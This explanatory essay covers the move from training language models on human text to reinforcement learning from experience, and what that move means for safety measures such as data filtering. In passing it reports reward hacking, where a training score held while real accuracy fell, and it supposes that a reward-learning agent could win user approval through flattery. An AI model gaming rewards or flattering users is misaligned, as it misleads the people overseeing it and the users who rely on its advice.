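# Learning from experience instead of human text: the evidence for the shift and what it means for safety measures on training data

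## What does it mean for an AI to learn from experience instead of human text?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. For years, these models learned almost entirely from text that people had written for other purposes, such as web pages, books and computer code. Developers now also use large-scale training in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the data that an agent produces by interacting with a task *experience*. Some researchers expect experience to replace human text as the main source of what AI agents learn, as David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in a 2025 essay.

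A shift to learning from experience would matter for safety because many protective measures are applied to text before training begins. In data filtering, developers remove certain documents, such as those containing dangerous knowledge, so that the model never learns from them. Filtering doesn't directly control what an agent might later discover by trial and error.

### Learning by prediction

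Training starts with pretraining. Developers assemble a very large collection of text, the corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in the corpus the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example shrinks the vocabulary to four candidates, and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The real text continues with "all". The loss for this one token is

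loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that really came next)

which here is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. Had the text continued with "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08, about 2.53. A prediction made with full confidence and borne out costs nothing, and the cost climbs steeply as the probability of the right token approaches zero. The training procedure averages the loss over a batch of text and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average. If the shift raises the probability of "all" to 0.60, the loss on that token drops to about 0.51.

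The procedure then moves to the next position and feeds in the real word, even if the model would have chosen a different one, so the model's output never affects what comes next. Nobody has to label the text, because it contains the right answer at every position. The model needs more than grammar to get the loss very low. Finishing "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic, and finishing a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* takes a fact about English literature. The pretraining loss is the average loss on text held back from training, and it measures how badly the model predicts new text.

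### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that actions that brought higher reward become more likely. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces this loop with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. It earns reward whenever the room is near the target, and over many episodes (complete attempts) it learns to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm, with no record of a well-run thermostat to copy.

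A language model's actions are pieces of text. In a coding task, for example, the model might have to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The environment is a sandbox that runs the code against a set of unit tests, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Rewards computed by an automatic check like this are called verifiable rewards. The model writes four solutions, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. The first and fourth pass, so each gets a reward of 1. The second doesn't sort the list and the third gives wrong answers for lists of even length, so both get 0.

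To learn from these numbers the procedure needs something to compare them with. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on running this kind of training on a small budget, explains the widely used method GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Here the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two working solutions get an advantage of +1 and the two broken ones get −1. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the working solutions and lowers the probability of those in the broken ones. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so a pointless comment in a working solution gets as much as the line that sorts the list. A cap, typically about 20% in either direction, keeps each step small. For example, a token that had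 a probability of 0.30 gets no further credit in that step for rising above 0.36. The updated model then writes the next batch of attempts, and the process repeats.

If only one of the four attempts had passed, its advantage would have been about +1.7 and that of each failure about −0.6, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. But if all four fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Verma's first run failed this way, with the reward stuck at 0.000 for 156 steps. The method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, and for language models, pretraining has so far provided one.

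Pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) both adjust the probabilities of tokens, but in pretraining the tokens come from text someone else wrote, while in RL the model generates them. Mueller and Gao (2026) make this distinction in *Post-training*, a set of university lecture slides, when they contrast learning via experience with copying training data. Developers can search a pretraining corpus, count what it contains and remove parts of it before training starts. They can't do this with experience because the model produces it during training, and it changes with every update.

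Episodes have also grown far longer than one short function. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) shows figures from Microsoft AI for a million episodes in one day of a training run. The median mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes and a single turn. The median software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns, and the median web research task took 51 minutes and 89 turns. In these longer tasks, the agent acts, gets a result back and acts again. An agent doing web research receives human writing as observations, so experience and human text are not fully separate.

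### The order of training in 2026

Developers combine the two ways of learning in stages, usually pretraining, then supervised training on examples, then RL from human preferences, then RL with verifiable rewards. People contribute something different at each stage.

People write the text used in pretraining, though no longer all of it. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, puts typical corpora at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, which laboratories select from 10 to 20 times as much raw material. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, describes a corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from data NVIDIA had already released. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text and lists web pages, licensed and private datasets, physical texts,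 some users' chats, and synthetic data (text written by models).

The result is a base model, which continues text when a user would want an answer. Verma notes that if asked for the capital of France, it may respond with more quiz questions, because one quiz question often follows another in the corpus. Many developers now add mid-training, a further round of prediction on 100 to 500 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, science and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says mid-training is meant to prepare the model for RL, and cites an experiment in which the same RL recipe produced strong gains on Alibaba's Qwen, which had been trained on such text, and none on Meta's Llama, which had not. If that holds generally, how much a model can learn from experience still depends on the choice of text it was trained on beforehand.

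The model next trains on supervised examples, which pair instructions with good responses. It learns to imitate the responses using the same loss as in pretraining. People used to write these examples. The 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000, mainly written by people, according to Lambert. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models.

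RL from human preferences is used for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an answer is helpful or clear. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how likely a person is to pick one over the other. A gap of zero means that either answer is equally likely to be picked, and a gap of 2 means that the higher-scoring answer would be picked about 88% of the time. The scores then serve as the reward in RL. Because the scores only approximate what people want, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model being trained close to where it started.

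Anthropic still uses crowd workers to choose between answers, according to its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Elsewhere, human judgement has become indirect. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes 75,815 prompts from a well-known collection of human preferences but does not use the human verdicts during RL. An existing reward model supplies every score, so human judgement influences the new model only through whatever went into that reward model.

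With verifiable rewards, people supply tasks and a way to check the answers, but they do not need to supply solutions. The check can be flawed. Verma describes a run in which the training score held steady at 0.50 while accuracy on the real measure fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward without doing what the designers wanted.

Not every developer follows this order. *Rufus-Air* puts preference training last. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) leaves it out because every task in its RL data can be checked automatically. Training for DeepSeek's R1 (2025) alternated between supervised examples and RL. Lambert reports that in several of this year's recipes, developers train separate specialist models with extensive RL in each field and then merge their skills into one model, with nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

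### Four claims that need separate evidence

The claim that AI now learns from experience can mean any of four things, and some can be true when others are false. A company could use 90% of its computing power for RL while its staff write every task by hand. A chess program can start training with no human games and still depend on people for the rules and the definition of a win.

One claim is that *RL takes a growing share of training compute*, the computing power used to make a model. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, from early 2024 to late 2026, pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute, while post-training, which covers everything after pretraining including RL, rose from 5% to 55%. The total also grew, and if it grew about tenfold, the two companies still use about as much compute for pretraining as they did at the start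 of the period. Compute is also a poor measure of learning, since in RL the model has to write out a whole attempt before it gets any score. The shift affects safety measures on training text indirectly, because the model still learns from the filtered text first, but far more training now follows and could weaken the good conduct that the text instilled.

The claim that *new abilities come mostly from RL* has to be tested by comparing the same model before and after RL, rather than by looking at budgets. The comparison should allow many attempts at each problem, because a base model that solves a problem once in 64 tries already has the ability in some form. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In Verma's own runs, pass@1 rose by about two points after RL while pass@64 fell by about three, so the model had become more reliable at what it could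 already do. Those runs used a handful of processors, and they are weak evidence about what a frontier laboratory gets from RL on a vastly larger scale. The answer matters for data filtering. If RL mostly makes a model more reliable at what it learned in pretraining, knowledge missing from the corpus should tend to stay missing, but if RL builds new abilities, it may also rebuild the ones that developers filtered out.

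Another idea is that *agents can start with no human data*. To support it, a system would have to start from random parameters, as the thermostat did, and never train on human text. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which is often cited here, doesn't qualify because it started from a pretrained base model. DeepSeek applied RL to that model with no supervised examples beforehand, so R1-Zero did without human demonstrations of how to reason, but not without human text. If general-purpose agents ever do start with no human data, there will be no corpus to filter or to supplement with examples of good conduct.

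Finally, some people mean that *humans no longer supply the tasks and rewards*. Whether that is true of a system depends on who wrote the problems, unit tests and grading instructions. Automated scoring isn't enough to show it. Lambert says that current RL environments rely heavily on language models as graders where no automatic check exists, but people may still have decided what those graders should look for. As long as people make these decisions, they can shape the agent by means other than the corpus, by leaving out dangerous tasks and building good conduct into the reward. If models came to set both the tasks and the rewards, developers would lose that control too, and would have to rely on monitoring the agent during training and testing it afterwards.

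## What do Silver and Sutton claim, and who disagrees?

Silver and Sutton's April 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, is the best-known case for the shift. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern RL. Silver, once his doctoral student, led the work on AlphaGo, which beat the world's top Go players. They predict that experience will become the main way AI improves and will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems". Their argument is about ability. They say that useful text is running short, that imitation can improve AI only up to a point, and that an agent's own data gets better as the agent does.

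### Why human data might not be enough

Silver and Sutton write that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the sources that could still improve a strong agent. They give no figures. The best-known forecast of when text will run out is *Will we run out of data?*, by Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. In the first version, in 2022, they predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. In a 2024 revision they chose a later date, partly because carefully filtered web pages had worked well as training data and because a model can usefully train on the same text several times. They estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If training datasets kept growing as they had, developers would be training on the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

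A corpus of 50 trillion tokens, large by Lambert's standards for current models, would use about a sixth of that central estimate, so public text has probably not literally run out. Silver and Sutton make a narrower claim about how much of the remaining text can still improve a model, which token counts can't settle. For example, a model trained on a thousand introductions to algebra learns almost nothing from another one.

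Even unlimited human text would leave out whatever people have not yet discovered. Silver and Sutton think imitation alone "likely cannot" take a system past human ability in many important fields. They imagine an agent that learned to reason from the people of its day. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, a thousand years ago in terms of God, and three hundred years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world, which an agent that only copies human thought can't do. Training on human preferences has a similar limit. If an expert rates plans before anyone tries them, a plan whose merits the expert can't see earns no reward.

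The example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because knowledge that is missing from the data may still be within a model's reach. An unproved theorem can follow from axioms and techniques in existing textbooks, and a model that has read all of them may combine things no single mathematician knows. Sutton treats mathematics as a special case. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said mathematics is closer to computation or planning, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world by seeing consequences. The argument is therefore strongest for empirical questions, such as whether a drug works.

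Silver and Sutton's alternative is data that improves as the agent does. They argue that any fixed procedure for making synthetic data soon falls behind the model that learns from it. A stronger agent gets further on harder problems, so its attempts keep giving it something new to learn from. Their example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. But the agent needs a supply of harder problems to keep improving. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from tasks that it always solves or never solves, so an agent that has mastered its tasks can keep producing experience without learning from it.

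An agent may also learn less from experience than the amount of it suggests. Patel relayed a doubt from his friend Toby Ord, who noted that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Atari games, had to be trained separately for each game. Ord wondered whether rewards carry too little information to teach one system many things. Sutton answered that MuZero's designers never aimed to build a single agent for many games, and that an agent learns from everything it senses, with reward a small but crucial part. That answer fits the agents Sutton wants better than it fits language models trained with GRPO, where the score alone determines which of the model's tokens become more likely.

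### The agents they predict

Silver and Sutton expect four features to set these agents apart from chatbots. The first is that an agent would have one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. A health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices might follow sleep and activity for months and change its advice as it learned what worked. It could accept a worse result now for a better one much later. Training episodes in 2026 are longer than they used to be, but they are still far from lasting months.

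The agent's actions and observations would also go beyond dialogue. It might run code, use a computer through the same screen a person uses, or operate a telescope or a laboratory robot. Prototypes of computer-using agents existed when the essay came out. Current training, with its code sandboxes and web research tasks, comes closer to meeting this prediction than the other three.

Rewards would be *grounded*, meaning that they would measure the consequences of the agent's actions. A human judgement can be grounded if it depends on those consequences. For example, someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty is reporting what the recipe produced, whereas an expert who approves the recipe after only reading it is judging in advance. Many grounded signals, such as exam results, energy consumption or the level of carbon dioxide in the air, need no human opinion.

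Lastly, the agents would reason in ways that people do not. Silver and Sutton think human language is highly unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought, and suggest that an agent could discover better ones, perhaps using continuous quantities instead of words. The agent might also learn a *world model*, which predicts the effects of the agent's actions. Before suggesting a gym, the health assistant would predict how the suggestion would change the user's heart rate and sleep, and could compare that with the likely effect of suggesting a health podcast.

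### How people would still set the goal

No single grounded signal captures what a user wants. Silver and Sutton sketch a reward scheme with two levels to deal with this. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and puts out one number, the reward. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise that number. At the upper level, the reward network changes so that the user's feedback improves. If w stands for the parameters of the reward network, the two levels are:

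behaviour(w) = the behaviour that earns the most reward under w

best w = the w for which behaviour(w) gets the best feedback from the user

In their example, a user asks the agent to "improve my fitness", and the network turns this into a function of heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. Suppose the network first gives steps most of the weight, so the agent learns to urge long walks late in the evening. The user walks more but sleeps less, and after a few weeks complains of exhaustion. In response, the network gives sleep more weight, and the agent adapts to the new reward. In this way, a small amount of human data (one request and one complaint) could direct a large amount of autonomous learning from weeks of sensor readings.

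The scheme needs more human data than that count suggests. To connect the word "fitness" with heart rate and sleep, the network must already understand language and know something about health. Pretraining on human text is the only proven way to give a machine such general understanding. The upper level also has a weakness, since an agent could raise a user's satisfaction by flattery as well as by better advice.

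Silver and Sutton concede in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, but its experience includes people. Agents could therefore learn from many times more experience than human text while people still shape much of what they learn.

### The bitter lesson

Six years earlier, Sutton (2019) made a similar argument in *The Bitter Lesson*. He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation work best by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge look like one of the few ways to improve. Sutton wanted researchers to build in only the methods for making discoveries and let the agent make the discoveries itself.

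Many people have since used that essay to justify scaling up language models, which use enormous amounts of computation. Sutton told Patel that he finds the case ambiguous, because language models improve with more computation until they exhaust the data on the internet, but they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them and become another instance of the essay's lesson.

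Sutton said later in the interview that the historical pattern was an observation about one 70-year period and need not apply to the next. The older systems that lost out also often relied on rules that experts had written by hand. Pretraining uses a general learning method to get its knowledge from text, so it partly resembles the methods that won in Sutton's comparison.

### Is a language model the wrong place to start?

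The 2025 essay is compatible with a weaker claim and a stronger one. The weaker claim is that pretraining gives the agent a start, and the agent then learns mostly from experience. Silver and Sutton wrote that current technology, with the right algorithms, already offered a strong enough foundation, and their examples, AlphaProof and DeepSeek's R1, both drew on human data. The stronger claim, which both men now hold, is that an agent should not start from human text at all.

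Sutton's main complaint to Patel was that a language model has no goal, so nothing makes one answer better than another. He said it learns to predict what a person would say, whereas a model of the world would predict what will happen. A user's unexpected reply doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't count as a surprise in Sutton's sense. Patel objected that predicting the next token does consist of guessing and then correcting the guess. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should output, and gives no information about how the world would respond.

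Patel defended the weaker claim. Imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right, and RL can then reinforce those successes. Verma's failed run is a small example of what happens without them. Patel also pointed to the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton did not accept that pretraining supplies prior knowledge in this sense. He said that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and that pretraining has no standard of truth to check a guess against. This is a fair point about pretraining alone, but it is a much weaker objection to pretraining followed by RL, because a unit test or a proof checker can then check the guesses that came from text.

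Sutton's argument about learning after deployment is stronger. It relies on the *big world hypothesis*, the idea that the world is too large to teach an agent everything in advance. New employees, for example, become useful by getting to know particular clients and how their company works. Sutton wants agents to store such knowledge in their parameters as they work, whereas a language model has to keep it in the context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once.

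Patel agreed that agents will need to learn continually, wherever they start. A further objection, from the discussion around *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, is that a system can learn continually even if the language model inside it does not, for example by keeping notes and consulting them later. The remaining dispute is whether starting from a language model gets in the way. Sutton thinks it does, because researchers who begin with human knowledge become locked into it and then lose to people with more scalable methods. He admitted that his psychological explanation for this was speculation.

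### Evolution and the newborn zebra

Much of the interview was about how animals learn. Sutton said infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples to copy, and squirrels learn about the world without going to school. He regards language as a thin veneer, and thinks researchers who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel countered with anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic. The hunt involves so many steps, from making bait to preparing the meat safely, that nobody could reason them all out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the account but considered such imitation a small addition to trial and error.

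Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, challenged the comparison with animals in October 2025. He argued that animals don't start from nothing, because evolution has already given them much of their ability. A zebra can run soon after birth, which would be impossible if it had to discover running by twitching its muscles at random. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain on human text as a crude substitute and then apply RL to a system that already has some ability. If Karpathy is right, the squirrel supports Patel's side of the argument, because it was also born with abilities it didn't have to learn.

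Sutton's remarks to Patel suggest how he might answer. He insists that animals get no examples of the right action in nature. Evolution fits that view because it preserves whatever helped earlier animals survive, so the zebra's head start comes from consequences rather than imitation. Sutton also suggests a different head start for machines, in which one digital agent could learn about the world and developers could then copy its network as the starting point for the next. He expects this to save far more effort than learning from people would.

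Copying a trained agent would spare later agents from learning from scratch, but the first agent would still have to do it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the zebra, and nobody knows how much experience a general-purpose agent would need if it began with random parameters. Karpathy's position has a practical advantage for now because pretraining already works.

### Two companies betting on experience

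Silver is testing the stronger claim at Ineffable Intelligence, the London company he founded after leaving Google DeepMind. Muvija M reported for Reuters that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and Nvidia, Google and the British government also invested. The company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs without human-generated data. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, this rules out pretraining. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided "an amazing shortcut", and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. He expects attempts to reach superintelligence through language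 models to fail.

Ineffable made a deal in June for computing on Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September, six more people had joined with the title of cofounder, four of them from DeepMind, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Three of those four had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a 2019 program that could beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft II.

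Ineffable is so far known for its money and staff, not for any system it has trained. Sequoia Capital writes that Silver "is proving" that agents can develop non-human strategies purely from an environment, but Sequoia is an investor, and the achievement it describes is his earlier work on Go. Success at games is limited evidence here, because Silver and Sutton themselves wrote that earlier RL agents never made the leap from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended real-world problems. Ineffable has to make that leap without the human text that gave language models their breadth.

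In July 2026, Sutton left Keen Technologies, a startup run by the programmer John Carmack, and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In his announcement, quoted in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), he described current deep-learning methods as "weak and inefficient" and called for fundamentally new ideas. This is much harsher than the 2025 essay, which described today's technology as a good enough foundation. Sutton's plan also differs from Silver's, since Ineffable is scaling up RL while Oak Lab wants to rework the underlying learning methods.

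Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter agent that keeps learning as it runs and uses about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. A single processor in a modern AI data centre uses hundreds of watts. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and he and his co-founder Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed announced a funding round in November but didn't give the amount. Sequoia co-led it with Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (2026). Sequoia also co-led Ineffable's round, so the two investments are not fully independent signs of investor confidence.

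The nearest thing to evidence for Oak Lab's approach is academic work that predates the company. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published the algorithm in *Nature* in 2024. It resets a few little-used units of the network during training. In their experiments, networks trained this way remained able to learn new tasks, while networks trained the ordinary way gradually lost that ability. But losing the ability to learn new tasks is a different problem from forgetting old ones, and the networks were tiny compared with the agent Oak Lab wants to build.

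## What have systems achieved with little or no human data?

Go is the clearest case of a machine learning without human examples. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly by copying experts. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and was far stronger. Researchers have since applied similar methods to mathematics and programming, often in systems with "zero" in their names, but those systems relied on much more human input, above all text.

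### Go, chess and shogi, 2016–2018

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. One of its neural networks had first learned to predict expert moves from millions of examples, then improved through reinforcement learning. DeepMind's engineers also hand-coded some of the features that described the board to the program.

AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network that starts with random parameters. For any board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and +1 that predicts who will win.

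Before each move, the program searches ahead by running 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. A simulation follows one line of play, and at every position along the way it picks the move with the highest score:

score = average value + c × network's probability × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

The average value comes from earlier simulations that tried the move, c is a constant, and total visits counts the simulations that have tried any move from that position. The second part of the score favours moves with a high probability but few visits. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program includes this estimate in the averages for all the moves that led there.

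The moves that the search visits most are usually better than the ones the network would pick alone, so the network is trained to match each move's share of the visits. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.4, but the search visits A 400 times and B 1,200 times. The training targets are then 0.25 and 0.75. Training also moves the network's predicted value towards the final result, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Learning moves this way is still a form of imitation, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining, but the network imitates its own search instead of a person. As the network improves, the search gets stronger and produces better moves for the network to imitate.

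After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60 to 0 online in January 2017. The match against Master is the better test of whether human data helps, because Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. The test is imperfect because Master also used handcrafted features.

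Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network purely to predict human moves. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. That supports Silver and Sutton's point that imitation alone has a ceiling. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

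The next program, AlphaZero, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network for each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. That speed depended on 5,000 specialised processors generating games in parallel. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Against Elmo, the computer shogi champion, it won 90 and lost 8. *Learning to Play* (2026), an account of RL in games, calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong, with "general" covering three board games.

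### Why it worked for board games

People still gave AlphaGo Zero some knowledge, although Google DeepMind (2017) announced that it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They supplied the exact rules, a scoring method, a network structure that matched the grid of the board, and the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, because chess and shogi lack it.

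AlphaGo Zero relied heavily on being given the rules of Go. They let it work out exactly which position would follow any move, so it could search through hundreds of continuations before choosing one. Without this search, the fully trained network was rated 3,055, compared with 5,185 with it. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. The network alone was slightly weaker than the complete 2015 version of AlphaGo.

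Having a clear winner solved the problem that stopped Verma's first run, where every attempt failed. Even when two players move at random in Go, one of them wins, so the system can learn from its first games. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player, which keeps the difficulty about right without anyone designing harder tasks. Silver and colleagues wrote that their approach applies most directly to "zero-sum games of perfect information", where one side's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole board.

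### AlphaProof and mathematical proof

Mathematics has exact rules too, but no opponent and no single starting position. AlphaProof combines an AlphaZero-style search with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built.

AlphaProof's network was first pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, which it went through roughly 50 times. It then learned from about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, a public library of mathematics written in Lean. Hubert and colleagues call the pretraining "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller set of formal proofs.

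RL came next, with Lean as the environment. The agent observes what it may assume and what remains to be proved, then writes a *tactic*, a short command that carries out one step. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the updated assumptions and goals. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", for example, the agent could use one tactic to assume P and Q, and another to split the goal into proving Q and proving P. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, so it learns to find short proofs. The network trains only on the agent's successful attempts and on the human proofs in Mathlib, which still make up a tenth of each training batch.

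The agent also needed problems to prove. People had written about a million suitable ones in ordinary language, and a version of Google's Gemini model translated them into about 80 million formal statements. Experts had first translated some 2,500 problems by hand to train it. Many of the model's translations were wrong, but the errors did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the agent can try to prove or disprove. Producing the formal statements took about 100,000 processor-days, more than the 80,000 that the agent spent learning from them.

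At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. This was the first medal-level performance by an AI system.

People and models trained on human data also helped during the competition. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly ruled out most of the wrong ones. For each problem it solved, AlphaProof then spent two to three days on further RL, practising on variants that Gemini had helped to write. AlphaProof is good evidence that experience can take a system well beyond the proofs it started with, but because DeepMind used human data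 at every stage, it doesn't show that a system can do without such data.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek's R1-Zero by applying GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to a base model, without a proof checker or search. They showed it no worked examples first because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try. They used a short template to tell the model to reason before answering. It wrote 16 attempts at each question, and simple rules rewarded a correct final answer and the right format. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

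On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question. The model's attempts also grew longer, and it increasingly went back to check its work or try another approach, though nobody had given it examples of doing so.

But the base model had already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning. According to the model's preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the corpus held 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, about 50 times as much text as AlphaProof's. It included so much mathematics and code that it exposed the base model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". With a starting score of 15.6%, the base model already got about one answer in six right, which gave GRPO successes to reinforce. Whether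 RL then created a new ability or drew out one the model had already learned from the text is a separate question.

Human data still seems to have helped, mainly on tasks where a rule couldn't check the answer. R1-Zero, which trained without it, mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and was often hard to read. The finished R1 model, which also trained on written examples and human preferences, scored 79.8% on the AIME, a math exam with answers a rule can check. That was only slightly higher than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model answers general requests, the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

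### Absolute Zero and its successors

R1-Zero still needed a set of questions with known answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement too by having one model both set the tasks and solve them.

All the tasks concern short computer programs. Suppose the model writes a program that sorts a list and returns the second item, and chooses the input 5, 2, 9. Python runs the program and returns 5. The model can then practise three kinds of task: predicting the output from the program and the input, finding an input that would give a certain output, and writing the program from examples of inputs and outputs with a short description. Python checks the answers and rejects proposed programs that crash or give different results when run twice.

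The reward for setting a task depends on how often the model solves it:

task-setting reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all or none succeed

The model receives a reward of 0.75 for a task it solves once in four attempts, 0.25 for one it solves three times in four, and nothing for one it always or never solves. The reward is therefore highest for tasks the model can only just solve, and these get harder as it improves. This is one way to keep an agent learning after it has mastered its earlier tasks.

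A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen's coding model improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics tests after training on tasks it made itself. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though every training task was about code. The previous best model of that size, trained on 57,000 selected problems, scored 48.6 overall. The two models started from different versions of Qwen, so the small gap doesn't prove that self-made tasks are better than human-made ones, but they were at least a workable replacement.

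The result depended heavily on the starting model. The same method raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 13.2 points and a 3-billion-parameter one by 5.7, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by only 3.2. Zhao and colleagues designed the three kinds of task and wrote the instructions for proposing them. They also supplied one starting program, which returned its input unchanged, though they say the model could have begun without it. The Llama version occasionally produced reasoning that worried the researchers, who called for more work on safety in this kind of training. When a model chooses its own tasks, people lose a chance to notice problems early.

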